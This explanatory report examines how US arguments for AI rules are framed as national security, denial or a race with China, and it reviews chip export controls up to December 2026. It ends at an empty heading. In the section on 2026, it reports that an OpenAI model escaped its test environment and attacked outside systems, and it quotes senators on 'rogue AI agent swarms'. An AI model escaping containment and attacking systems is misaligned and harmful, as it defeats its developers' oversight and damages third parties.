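# National security and competition with China as arguments for AI rules

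## What does it mean to argue for AI rules as national security or competition with China?

AI rules are the laws, orders and agency requirements that tell companies what they must or must not do when they build, release or export artificial intelligence. People in the United States defend such rules on grounds of safety (accidents, misuse and systems that escape human control), ethics (for example, discrimination or privacy), national security, or competition with China. The last two have been familiar arguments in Washington for about a decade. Senator Ted Cruz warned in 2016 against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia, as Mollenkamp recounts in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article of October 2018.

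Choosing among these grounds means choosing a frame, the consideration a speaker puts first when arguing for a policy. The frame matters because it can affect a proposal's political feasibility, which is the chance that the people whose agreement it needs will adopt it and keep it, given what they want. Keeping a rule counts as much as adopting it, so a rule that one president signs and the next withdraws was feasible only briefly.

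Political scientists call it emphasis framing when a speaker tries to shift opinion by stressing one consideration over another. In a standard account, *Framing Theory* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman treat a person's attitude to a proposal as a weighted sum, Σ vᵢ × wᵢ, where vᵢ is how good or bad the proposal looks on one consideration and wᵢ is how much that consideration counts at the moment. A frame can change the total by changing only the weights. Suppose a legislator rates a testing rule +2 for national security and −3 for its burden on business. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is −0.5, and she opposes the rule. If a speech about cyberattacks moves the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, the total becomes +0.5, though she has learned nothing new about the rule. In one survey that Chong and Druckman cite, 85% of respondents would let a hate group hold a rally when interviewers stressed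 free speech, but only 45% when they stressed public safety. A frame works only if the listener already understands the consideration and finds it relevant, and in real politics an opponent is usually pushing the weights the other way.

Changing the argument for a rule can also change who supports it, because drafters tend to rewrite a rule to fit the reason they give for it. A civil liberties group might support government testing of AI models if officials publish the results, then withdraw its support if the results become secret. A member of Congress who cares mostly about defense might oppose the testing until the results are secret.

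### Four arguments that sound alike

People use "national security" and "competition with China" loosely, to refer to at least three different arguments. Including the safety argument, there are four to distinguish.

The **safety argument** is that AI needs rules because systems may cause serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. It applies to systems from any country and to harm to people in any country.

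The **threat argument** is the narrower claim that powerful models can endanger the nation if attackers use them or thieves steal them. The attacker might be a foreign intelligence service or a lone criminal. The argument can involve China but doesn't depend on it.

The **denial argument** is that AI needs rules to keep chips, models or know-how from China, a rival state. Such rules mostly restrict sales and transfers abroad, and they may require very little of a company that builds and sells at home.

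The **race argument** is that the United States must develop or spread AI faster than China, so people should judge any policy by its effect on that lead. People can use this argument for or against a rule, depending on whether they expect the rule to speed up or slow down the United States.

"National security" can mean the threat argument or the denial argument, and "competition with China" can mean denial or race. Politicians switch between these arguments. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill in 2026 requiring certain chips to carry technology that verifies their location, its chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about "winning the AI arms race." He was using the race argument to support a denial measure. Mollenkamp also quotes Representative Andy Barr, who cited the same race to call for more coal power for data centers, and Representative Gregory Meeks, who cited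 it to attack the Trump administration for allowing some chip exports to China.

The denial and race arguments can conflict. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official, told Mollenkamp that policymakers are torn between preventing China from developing the technology and getting it to depend on American technology. The denial argument is a reason to refuse to sell China a chip, but someone who thinks the lead consists of market share could want to sell it.

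### One testing rule, argued four ways

The difference is easiest to see with a single rule. Suppose a developer had to give the government each frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time) for a month of testing before release, and had to fix any serious problem the testers found. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 concerns a similar but voluntary arrangement. An advocate could defend the compulsory version in four ways.

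| Argument | The case for testing | What testers would look for | What an opponent would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A flawed model can hurt people, and the public should not be the first to find out. | Any serious failure, including behavior its makers cannot control | Serious harm is unlikely, or testing would not catch it |
| Threat | A model may help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon. | Skill at hacking or weapons work; how well the developer guards the model against theft | The model adds little to what attackers have, or testing would miss what it adds |
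| Denial | Officials should know what a model can do before China can copy it or buy access. | Abilities of military or intelligence value | China has the equivalent already, or limits on foreign access would be enough |
| Race | Tested models win customers and allies, and one disaster could set American AI back years. | Whatever buyers and allies worry about | Testing slows American developers more than it helps them |

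The argument in the last row is the weakest. An opponent of testing can accept the premise of the race argument in full and reach the opposite conclusion. Each month of testing gives Chinese developers a month to catch up, and a company that releases four models a year faces that delay four times. The advocate answers that trust and avoided disasters are worth more than the lost months. That may be true, but the delay is certain and easy to count, while the benefit is a guess about the future, and the advocate has already agreed that the lead is what matters. Opponents of regulation regularly use the same premise. The administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, which Mollenkamp quotes, links global leadership in AI to a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape."

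The threat argument is harder to turn against AI rules. If a model can help a stranger break into a hospital network, that remains true however fast China is moving. An opponent has to dispute the facts, for example by arguing that the danger is exaggerated or the tests are poor. One serious objection accepts the threat but points out that defenders also use strong models, to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, so a month's delay hurts them too. This supports giving trusted defenders the model early, but hardly supports releasing it untested. An opponent can also say that a Chinese model with the same abilities will be out in a few months anyway. This weakens the case for holding a model back, but the government still has good reason to know what is coming.

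*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) shows what the threat argument could look like as policy. It proposes that developers write a "national security case" for each frontier system before deployment, setting out claims about the system's risks. After deployment, they would have to report any event that weakened one of those claims. A government agency could then investigate and direct all relevant developers to change their security and safety procedures. The paper takes its models from civilian nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. These duties would bind American companies because of what their systems might let someone do, so a claim about whether the US or China is ahead does not rebut them.

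The denial argument only weakly supports the testing rule. Testing a model doesn't stop China from getting it unless the test triggers some limit on who can have the model, and a legislator who cares only about denial may prefer to pass that limit without the test.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Emphasis framing concerns opinion, whereas securitization theory concerns what officials may do once people accept that an issue is a matter of survival. The classic statement of the theory is *Security* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. It describes securitization as the process by which a speaker persuades an audience that an issue threatens survival and so warrants exceptional measures. Scholars call this approach the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute with which Buzan and Wæver were associated.

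A speaker, usually someone whose position carries weight, such as a minister or a general, declares that something with a claim to survive is in mortal danger. That thing is often the state, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists other candidates, including an industry, a national identity and an ecosystem. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) quotes the characteristic form of the claim from the 1998 book: "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant."

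This is only an attempt, or "securitizing move," until an audience accepts it. If the audience does, the issue leaves ordinary politics, where people argue over budgets and trade-offs, and officials may take steps that the usual rules would not allow. The amount of harm an issue causes does not determine whether this happens. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, as Critical Legal Thinking notes, yet governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

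The theory is weak on who counts as the audience, a question the 1998 book barely covers. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the later research, describes an improvement by the political scientist Paul Roe, who distinguishes an audience's moral support from its formal mandate. A leader can get one without the other. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq but won the vote he needed in Parliament. It therefore matters which audience a frame for AI rules is meant to reach, since a message that persuades voters may not sway a committee, and a committee may act on a threat that voters rarely think about. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to advanced AI, adds that people put up little resistance to claims about abstract threats when they have no direct experience to compare them with.

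The theory applies to more of the four arguments than advocates may expect. Warnings that AI could end humanity are also securitizing moves, as *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) points out. In its gravest form, the safety argument has the same structure as the threat argument, with humanity in place of the nation. The theory also fits the race argument, at least in its more heated versions. He and Heeks, who reviewed 62 academic publications on the subject, find that talk of an "arms race" or "cold war" casts the other state as a threat that justifies exceptional steps, while talk of "competition" does not.

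Those exceptional steps can remove rules as well as add them. When Representative Brett Guthrie said in January 2026 that the United States was in an AI arms race with China, his committee was considering a bill to let the president waive certain environmental requirements for critical mineral refineries.

A threat can be both real and securitized. As Taureck insists, the theory is a tool for studying what happens when people call something a security issue. AI has civilian and military uses, and software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are. He and Heeks list both points among the reasons some scholars give for treating AI as a security matter. But the theory's founders thought the label had serious drawbacks. Wæver regarded security as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics. In *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, a much later reply to critics, Wæver and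 Buzan (2020) wrote that securitization inevitably replaces argument with claims of necessity, narrows choices and gives a smaller elite more power. They also allowed that it can focus attention and resources on an important problem, and that whether the urgency justifies the harm depends on the case.

Two of the costs bear directly on AI rules, and the first is secrecy. Accepting the label means accepting that officials may keep information from the public. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) points out that people may then lack the facts they would need to demand a return to normal politics. Security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in a program. In the testing example, an agency could easily classify a report on a model's hacking skill, and then neither outside researchers nor rival companies could check it.

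The other is executive discretion. In *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, Roe describes the theorist Claudia Aradau's argument that security politics necessarily brings fast-track decisions and produces categories of enemies. In the starkest version, the executive decides both that an emergency exists and what to do about it. Floyd objects that few securitizations now take that form. That seems fair for the United States, where security measures commonly rest on statutes. In those cases Congress has granted the discretion in advance, so the thing to examine is how much it granted.

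### The American institutions that decide

Arguing for AI rules as national security or competition with China can change which members of Congress consider a bill first, if the argument shapes the bill's text. This matters because most bills die in committee. Broad rules for technology companies usually go to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Export controls go to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, and military matters go to the Armed Services committees.

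Even a bill that clears committee may never get a vote of its own, so sponsors look to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members attach other measures to it because it is so likely to become law. A proposal with a plausible link to defense is easier to justify adding.

Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring listed goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department administers them, mainly under a 2018 statute that lets it add items to the list or restrict particular foreign buyers without a new vote in Congress. Congress also exempted most of this work from the public-comment and court-review procedures that bind ordinary regulators. The law therefore already provides the exceptional treatment that securitization theorists describe, which is a large part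 of why a security argument can produce quick action on chips.

The president can act quickly by executive order, which directs federal agencies in using powers they already have. An order cannot create a new legal duty for companies unless a statute supports it, and a later president can revoke it with a signature.

States also pass AI laws, which is why much of the federal debate is about preemption, a federal rule that bars or overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption can come with strong national requirements or almost none, so a call for "one national standard" is hard to judge without knowing what the standard would require.

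The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would probably do the testing. It is a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models and has relied largely on voluntary agreements with their developers. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

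## Why did safety language lose ground in 2025, and how far has it returned?

In 2023 "safety" was the usual official word for governing advanced AI. President Biden signed an executive order that October on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit days later, and each country founded an AI Safety Institute. By the middle of 2025 Biden's order had been revoked and both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. In September 2026 senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill.

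### What changed in 2025 besides the words

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It committed the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." Legal requirements changed as well as language. Biden's order had put duties on companies that developed models and computing clusters, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group, and those duties lapsed. Trump also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order and have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy.

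On February 11 Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris AI Action Summit, a successor to the British summit of 2023. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). His subject was "AI opportunity," and he said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety." He gave two reasons to be suspicious of safety arguments: large companies that ask for safety rules may want protection from competitors, and governments and companies had used AI to push social agendas, as when image generators depicted George Washington as black. Yet Vance kept the argument for denying AI to adversaries, promising to guard American AI and chips against theft and to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. The speech changed no program, but the United States refused to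 sign the summit's closing statement, which said AI should be inclusive, open, ethical and safe.

Three days later Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed his country's institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said its work "won't change," and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle told Parliament in a letter of February 24 (Kyle, 2025) that the new name better fitted the institute's concern with weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. But the institute did gain a team to work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse, and the government announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech." That exclusion alarmed several of the specialists quoted in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government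 agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The American institute became CAISI in June. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) announced the change and said that people had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security." This suggests that a security label may not protect a rule. Biden had based his reporting duties for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, a national defense statute, and the Trump administration treated that basis as a pretext.

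Much of the institute's work survived. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), kept its voluntary agreements with developers, and went on testing models for what Lutnick's department called "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Those examples omit loss of human control. New tasks included comparing American models with those of adversaries, searching foreign models for backdoors, and opposing "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, read this as the same core mission under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's reading fits the testing better,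 but Carvao's better describes the agency's purpose, because fighting foreign regulation is a different job from measuring danger.

The administration's AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July. The plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) directs NIST to remove misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. It also assigns CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, but doesn't require developers to submit to the testing. It proposes a military-led research program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on controlling AI systems. Many researchers would call that safety work, but the administration justified it by arguing that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behavior they can't predict. Just Security,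 a law and policy journal, observed that the plan "shies away from the word 'safety'" while still addressing misuse.

### What the word counts show

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of "safety," "security" and "China" across congressional hearings. The closest substitute is a comparison of two Senate appearances by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He mentioned AI safety dozens of times in 2023, but the term was absent from his testimony in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He also went from proposing an agency that would license powerful models in 2023, as the analyst Peter Wildeford recalls in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, to warning in 2025 against rules that would slow American companies down. Some of the difference comes from the purpose of the second hearing, though, which senators had called to discuss how to outmaneuver China, according to another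 Fortune report (2025).

In Trump's January order, the British press release and Lutnick's statement, the word "safety" appears only in the institutes' old names. None of the three mentions China. Lutnick's statement uses "national security" four times and refers to "adversary" AI, but the officials who dropped the word "safety" did not publicly cite a Chinese threat as their reason.

Even before its decline in 2025, "safety" may have been less central to American policy than the title of a summit would imply. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* maps which terms occur near one another in official texts from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's order. In the American texts, "risk" had the most links to other terms, and "safety" was not among the top five. In the Chinese texts, the leading term was *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. The study pools all three years, so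 it can't show the decline itself.

Two attempts to map opinion in Congress measure attitudes, which are only a rough guide to vocabulary. *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026) used one language model to collect every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. It found both parties preoccupied with China and split over existential risk only at the extremes. About 20 members seemed to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. It cautions that the method is noisy. For *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* (NOTUS), a journalist at the news outlet sorted 256 members by hand into those who felt positive about AI and those who felt negative, and called the results strikingly partisan. The two findings are compatible, because a party can be positive about AI in general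 and still contain a few people who fear it.

### Which explanation fits?

The change of administration is the explanation that best fits the dates. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. But the drift away from safety had begun earlier. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) points out that governments added innovation to the agenda at the Seoul summit of May 2024, even as 16 companies made safety commitments. The American election also can't fully explain Britain's decision to rename a government body. Fortune (2025) described Kyle's message as very similar to Vance's, but Britain announced the new name only three days after Vance spoke, which left little time to come up with it in response. The summits changed names too, from "Safety" to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026. *Behavioural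 Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) attributes each renaming to an independent cause but notes that they all moved in the same direction.

Industry lobbying is harder to date. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines AI companies' responses to the administration's request for advice on the Action Plan, and finds that they had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Amazon, for instance, argued that "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security. Those submissions came after Trump's order and Vance's speech, so the companies may have been repeating what the administration already believed. The same goes for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose policy director Richards (2025) praised the turn away from safety in March. The companies had plenty of money at stake and could have lobbied privately before the order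 and speech. Still, Vance told his audience to be wary of incumbents who ask for safety rules, which would be odd advice if he were speaking for those incumbents. Lobbying probably helped the change last, but there is little evidence that it started the change.

DeepSeek explains less of the decline in safety language than people often assume. The Chinese company's cheap and capable model alarmed American investors in the last week of January 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's AI order. When a reporter asked Trump whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no and called it "a very good development" (Internet Governance Project). Leaders of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party instead urged the White House to consider more chip controls, and at the committee's June hearing a member cited DeepSeek as a reason to require location verification on advanced chips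 (U.S. Congress 2025). DeepSeek strengthened the argument in Congress for denying China advanced chips, without obviously weakening the argument for safety. At the same hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said that no AI, American or Chinese, should come out "until we know it's safe," and his colleague Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, as Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported.

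The remaining explanation is that officials associated "safety" with policing speech. That association appears in Trump's order ("engineered social agendas"), Vance's speech, Lutnick's complaint about censorship, the British promise to leave free speech alone and the Action Plan's edits to the NIST guide. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic account of the Paris speech, groups "risk-averse" and "speech-limiting" regulation together. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts which work officials would cut. They dropped work on bias and misinformation but kept tests for weapons and hacking. If they had objected to every kind of caution, they would have cut those tests too.

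The word "safety" was also associated with Biden, which surely did not help it with Republicans, but some of them objected to more than the word. Senator Ted Cruz called even "standards" a "code word for regulation" at the May 2025 hearing, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. A different label would not have persuaded him to support a licensing agency. The election set off the change, and the dispute over speech made "safety" an easy target, but the underlying disagreement was about whether the government should restrain AI companies at all.

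### The partial return in 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model left the company's test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out around the same time.

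Politicians changed how they talked within days. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and told Altman that his subcommittee planned to investigate, as LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. According to people familiar with the talks, Coxon's resignation was the main reason for a safety bill that Cruz was negotiating with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz had spent the previous year attacking such rules. OpenAI also reversed its position. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and would support global standards even if that meant slower progress.

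In a letter pressing for a vote on their bill to have the government test advanced models, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote that recent "incidents of rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts that such systems could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure." Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes the letter along with several other joint efforts, including a bill to require a "kill switch." The senators combined the safety argument, that developers may be unable to contain their models, with the threat argument, that the nation's computer networks could be damaged. An incident in which an AI system carried out the attack supports both, so advocates can't tell from the reaction which argument persuaded people.

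Some members of Congress cared whether AI safety was treated as a national security matter. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said her bipartisan bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus."

The leaders who could have brought a bill to a vote were less persuaded. President Trump called the fears of AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and that with a moratorium on development, "we will lose our edge to China." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports these replies and adds that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that week. Thune wasn't sure his bill would get "any traction," and the House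 left for its election recess without acting.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, starting in January 2027. After the election, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that two Democrats and a Republican are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to concentrate on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, wants a joint committee modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. The word "safety" is back in official names, though the caucus pairs it with "innovation" and also promises to maintain American competitiveness.

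China has also remained part of the debate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was open to a verifiable pause in advanced AI if it included China, which he thought unlikely. Failing that, he proposed strong regulation in democracies, along with chip controls and tighter laboratory security to slow China down enough to make that regulation practical. In this version, the denial argument supports the safety argument, because blocking a rival's access leaves more time for caution at home.

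### Did events move politicians more than wording did?

The best evidence that events mattered more is that some proposals had not changed. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill in 2025, and loss of control was among the risks it covered. The bill drew much more attention in September 2026 with the same sponsors and text, so better wording can't be the cause. Solender notes that the parties now cooperate most often after crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed after the pandemic and the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol.

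The timing complicates this. The attack happened in July, but the rush of bipartisan activity came in September, after Coxon and the others had spoken. Congress is normally away in August, which may account for part of the delay. The rest of the delay suggests that an incident needs someone to interpret it, as securitization theory would predict. A researcher who gives up a job at a leading laboratory is harder to dismiss than an activist. Coxon's warning differed from earlier ones because he had given up such a job and his listeners could still remember the attack. He warned of human extinction, a plain safety argument, and apparently moved senators who had heard about China for years.

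The events that moved Cruz and Hawley did not move Trump and Johnson, who fell back on the race argument or denied the danger. Elections have done more than events to decide who controls the agenda, both from January 2025 and from January 2027. Even then, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and any AI safety bill that the new Congress passes will need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

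## What has the China argument achieved on chip export controls?

Export controls on AI chips are the strongest example of what the denial argument has achieved. Since October 2022, presidents of both parties have restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, mainly arguing that China's military would benefit from them. No federal rule on how American companies train or release models is nearly as strong. In early December 2026, Congress was close to writing several of the restrictions into statute. But the controls have been unstable. The Commerce Department dropped one major rule two days before companies had to comply, and in 2025 President Trump reopened sales of two chips that the government had restricted.

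### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, bases its chip controls on a score called "total processing performance." The score is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Since 2023 the main threshold has been 4,800. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia built for the Chinese market, does about 148 trillion and scores roughly 2,400. A further test divides the score by the chip's area, so that a manufacturer can't get around the limit by selling several small, dense chips in place of one big one.

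A company that wants to sell a chip above the threshold to a Chinese buyer must apply for a license. The bureau consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which can appeal its decision. The outcome depends mostly on the review policy that officials have set for that class of chip. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse nearly every application, while under "case-by-case review" they may approve one. Officials can change the review policy without changing the threshold.

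The bureau can also act against a single buyer or a single product. It can put a foreign company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, or notify a manufacturer by letter that a particular chip now needs a license, whatever its score.

This gives officials wide discretion, and they can tighten or loosen a control in days.

### Controls and reversals, 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rules covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. At first, the chip restrictions applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version of its A100 with slower connections. The Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed test a year later, and Nvidia responded by developing the H20 chip for China.

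In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It extended chip export licensing to most of the world because Chinese companies could obtain chips through third countries. Eighteen close allies could keep buying chips freely, while China, Russia and other embargoed countries could buy almost none. Other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced caps on the total computing power they could import. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

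Companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The department did not dispute that China should go without the chips, and the same day it issued new warnings about diversion to Chinese buyers. It objected that the rule made it too hard for the rest of the world to buy American chips, which is the race argument, and in this case that argument defeated a denial measure.

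The next two reversals concerned China itself. Trump restricted the H20 in April 2025, even though Nvidia had designed it to comply with the existing limits, and later allowed sales in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the financial site Parameter. In December he cleared the much stronger H200 for a 25% cut, according to Chief Investment Officer's *US House Passes $900B Defense Bill, Tightening Controls on Investments Into China*. These payments are hard to reconcile with the denial argument, because they don't make the chips any less useful to a foreign army. The arrangement makes sense only if officials had decided the chips were an acceptable risk, or that selling them had its own advantages.

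### The GAIN AI Act and the limits of a good frame

Congress had meanwhile tried to act through the defense bill. The GAIN AI Act, proposed by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would have required Nvidia and its competitor AMD to offer their controlled chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under arms embargo. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) called this "an 'America first' framing designed to appeal to the Trump administration."

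Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that White House officials urged members to reject the chip export measure in November 2025, and that congressional leaders left it out of the final defense bill in early December. The House then passed the bill by 312 votes to 112, with restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology. So the leaders were willing to use the defense bill against China, but not to limit Nvidia's sales.

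Banks's bill was an unusually clear test of framing. It drew on national security, rivalry with China and the president's own slogan, and it was attached to legislation that Congress was certain to pass. But the person whose agreement mattered most wanted the chip sales to go ahead, and the wording of the case against them did not change that.

### The three measures in the 2027 defense bill

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded quickly to the H200 decision by introducing the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025. All six original cosponsors were Republicans, according to a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action, *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). The draft required the administration to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20 and gave lawmakers 30 days to review them, Bloomberg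 Government reported in *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

Mast's committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove supported it after an amendment added a two-year ban on sales to China and other adversaries, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). The ban covered Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Commerce already barred Nvidia from selling them to China, so the amendment's main effect was to stop the president from reversing that policy. The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia's China win* (2026) called it "codifying existing export controls into law."

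The Chip Security Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, aims to curb smuggling by making exporters verify where their advanced chips are. The House version has sponsors from both parties. As drafted, exporters could verify locations through inspections, written attestations or a signal from the chip itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing.

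The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. The most important suppliers include ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. American law reaches these companies only indirectly, so the bill would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt matching restrictions.

A fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, addresses a gap in the 2018 export control statute, which covers sending a chip to China but generally not renting out the same chip over the internet from a data center in Malaysia. The bill would give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals, and the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026.

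By July 2026 OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH were all in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill, a package of changes assembled by the bill's managers. In exchange for their inclusion, a ban on Blackwell sales was cut from two years to 18 months, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions.

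Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the sponsors his consent on December 3, 2026. He was the last committee chair whose consent they needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the agreement and gives the most recent terms, which are in the table.

| Measure | What it would do | Who would have to comply | Supporters include |
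|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months; restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Nvidia, AMD and other chip sellers | Mast (R), Banks (R), Meeks (D), Warren (D) |
| Chip Security Act | Direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Companies that export the chips | Cotton (R), Foster (D), Warren (D) |
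| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment; give partner countries 150 days to align their controls | ASML, Tokyo Electron and other equipment makers | Scott (R), Warren (D) |

The MATCH Act, like OVERWATCH, became milder in negotiation. An earlier version would have banned equipment makers from servicing restricted tools in China, but the later version would allow it with American permission.

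The ban in OVERWATCH probably matters more than the review. Mast modeled the review on the one for arms sales, which Congress can stop only by passing a joint resolution that the president can veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. If chip reviews follow the same procedure, a president determined to grant a license will usually succeed. A statutory ban binds the president until it expires, but this one would last only 18 months, and the H200 would remain available to China case by case.

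None of this was law on December 4. Congressional leaders had not released the final text, both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had not publicly backed the three measures. During Scott's hearing on December 3, Trump posted only that the investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, should be free to carry on if investigators found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

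### Why this route works when others stall

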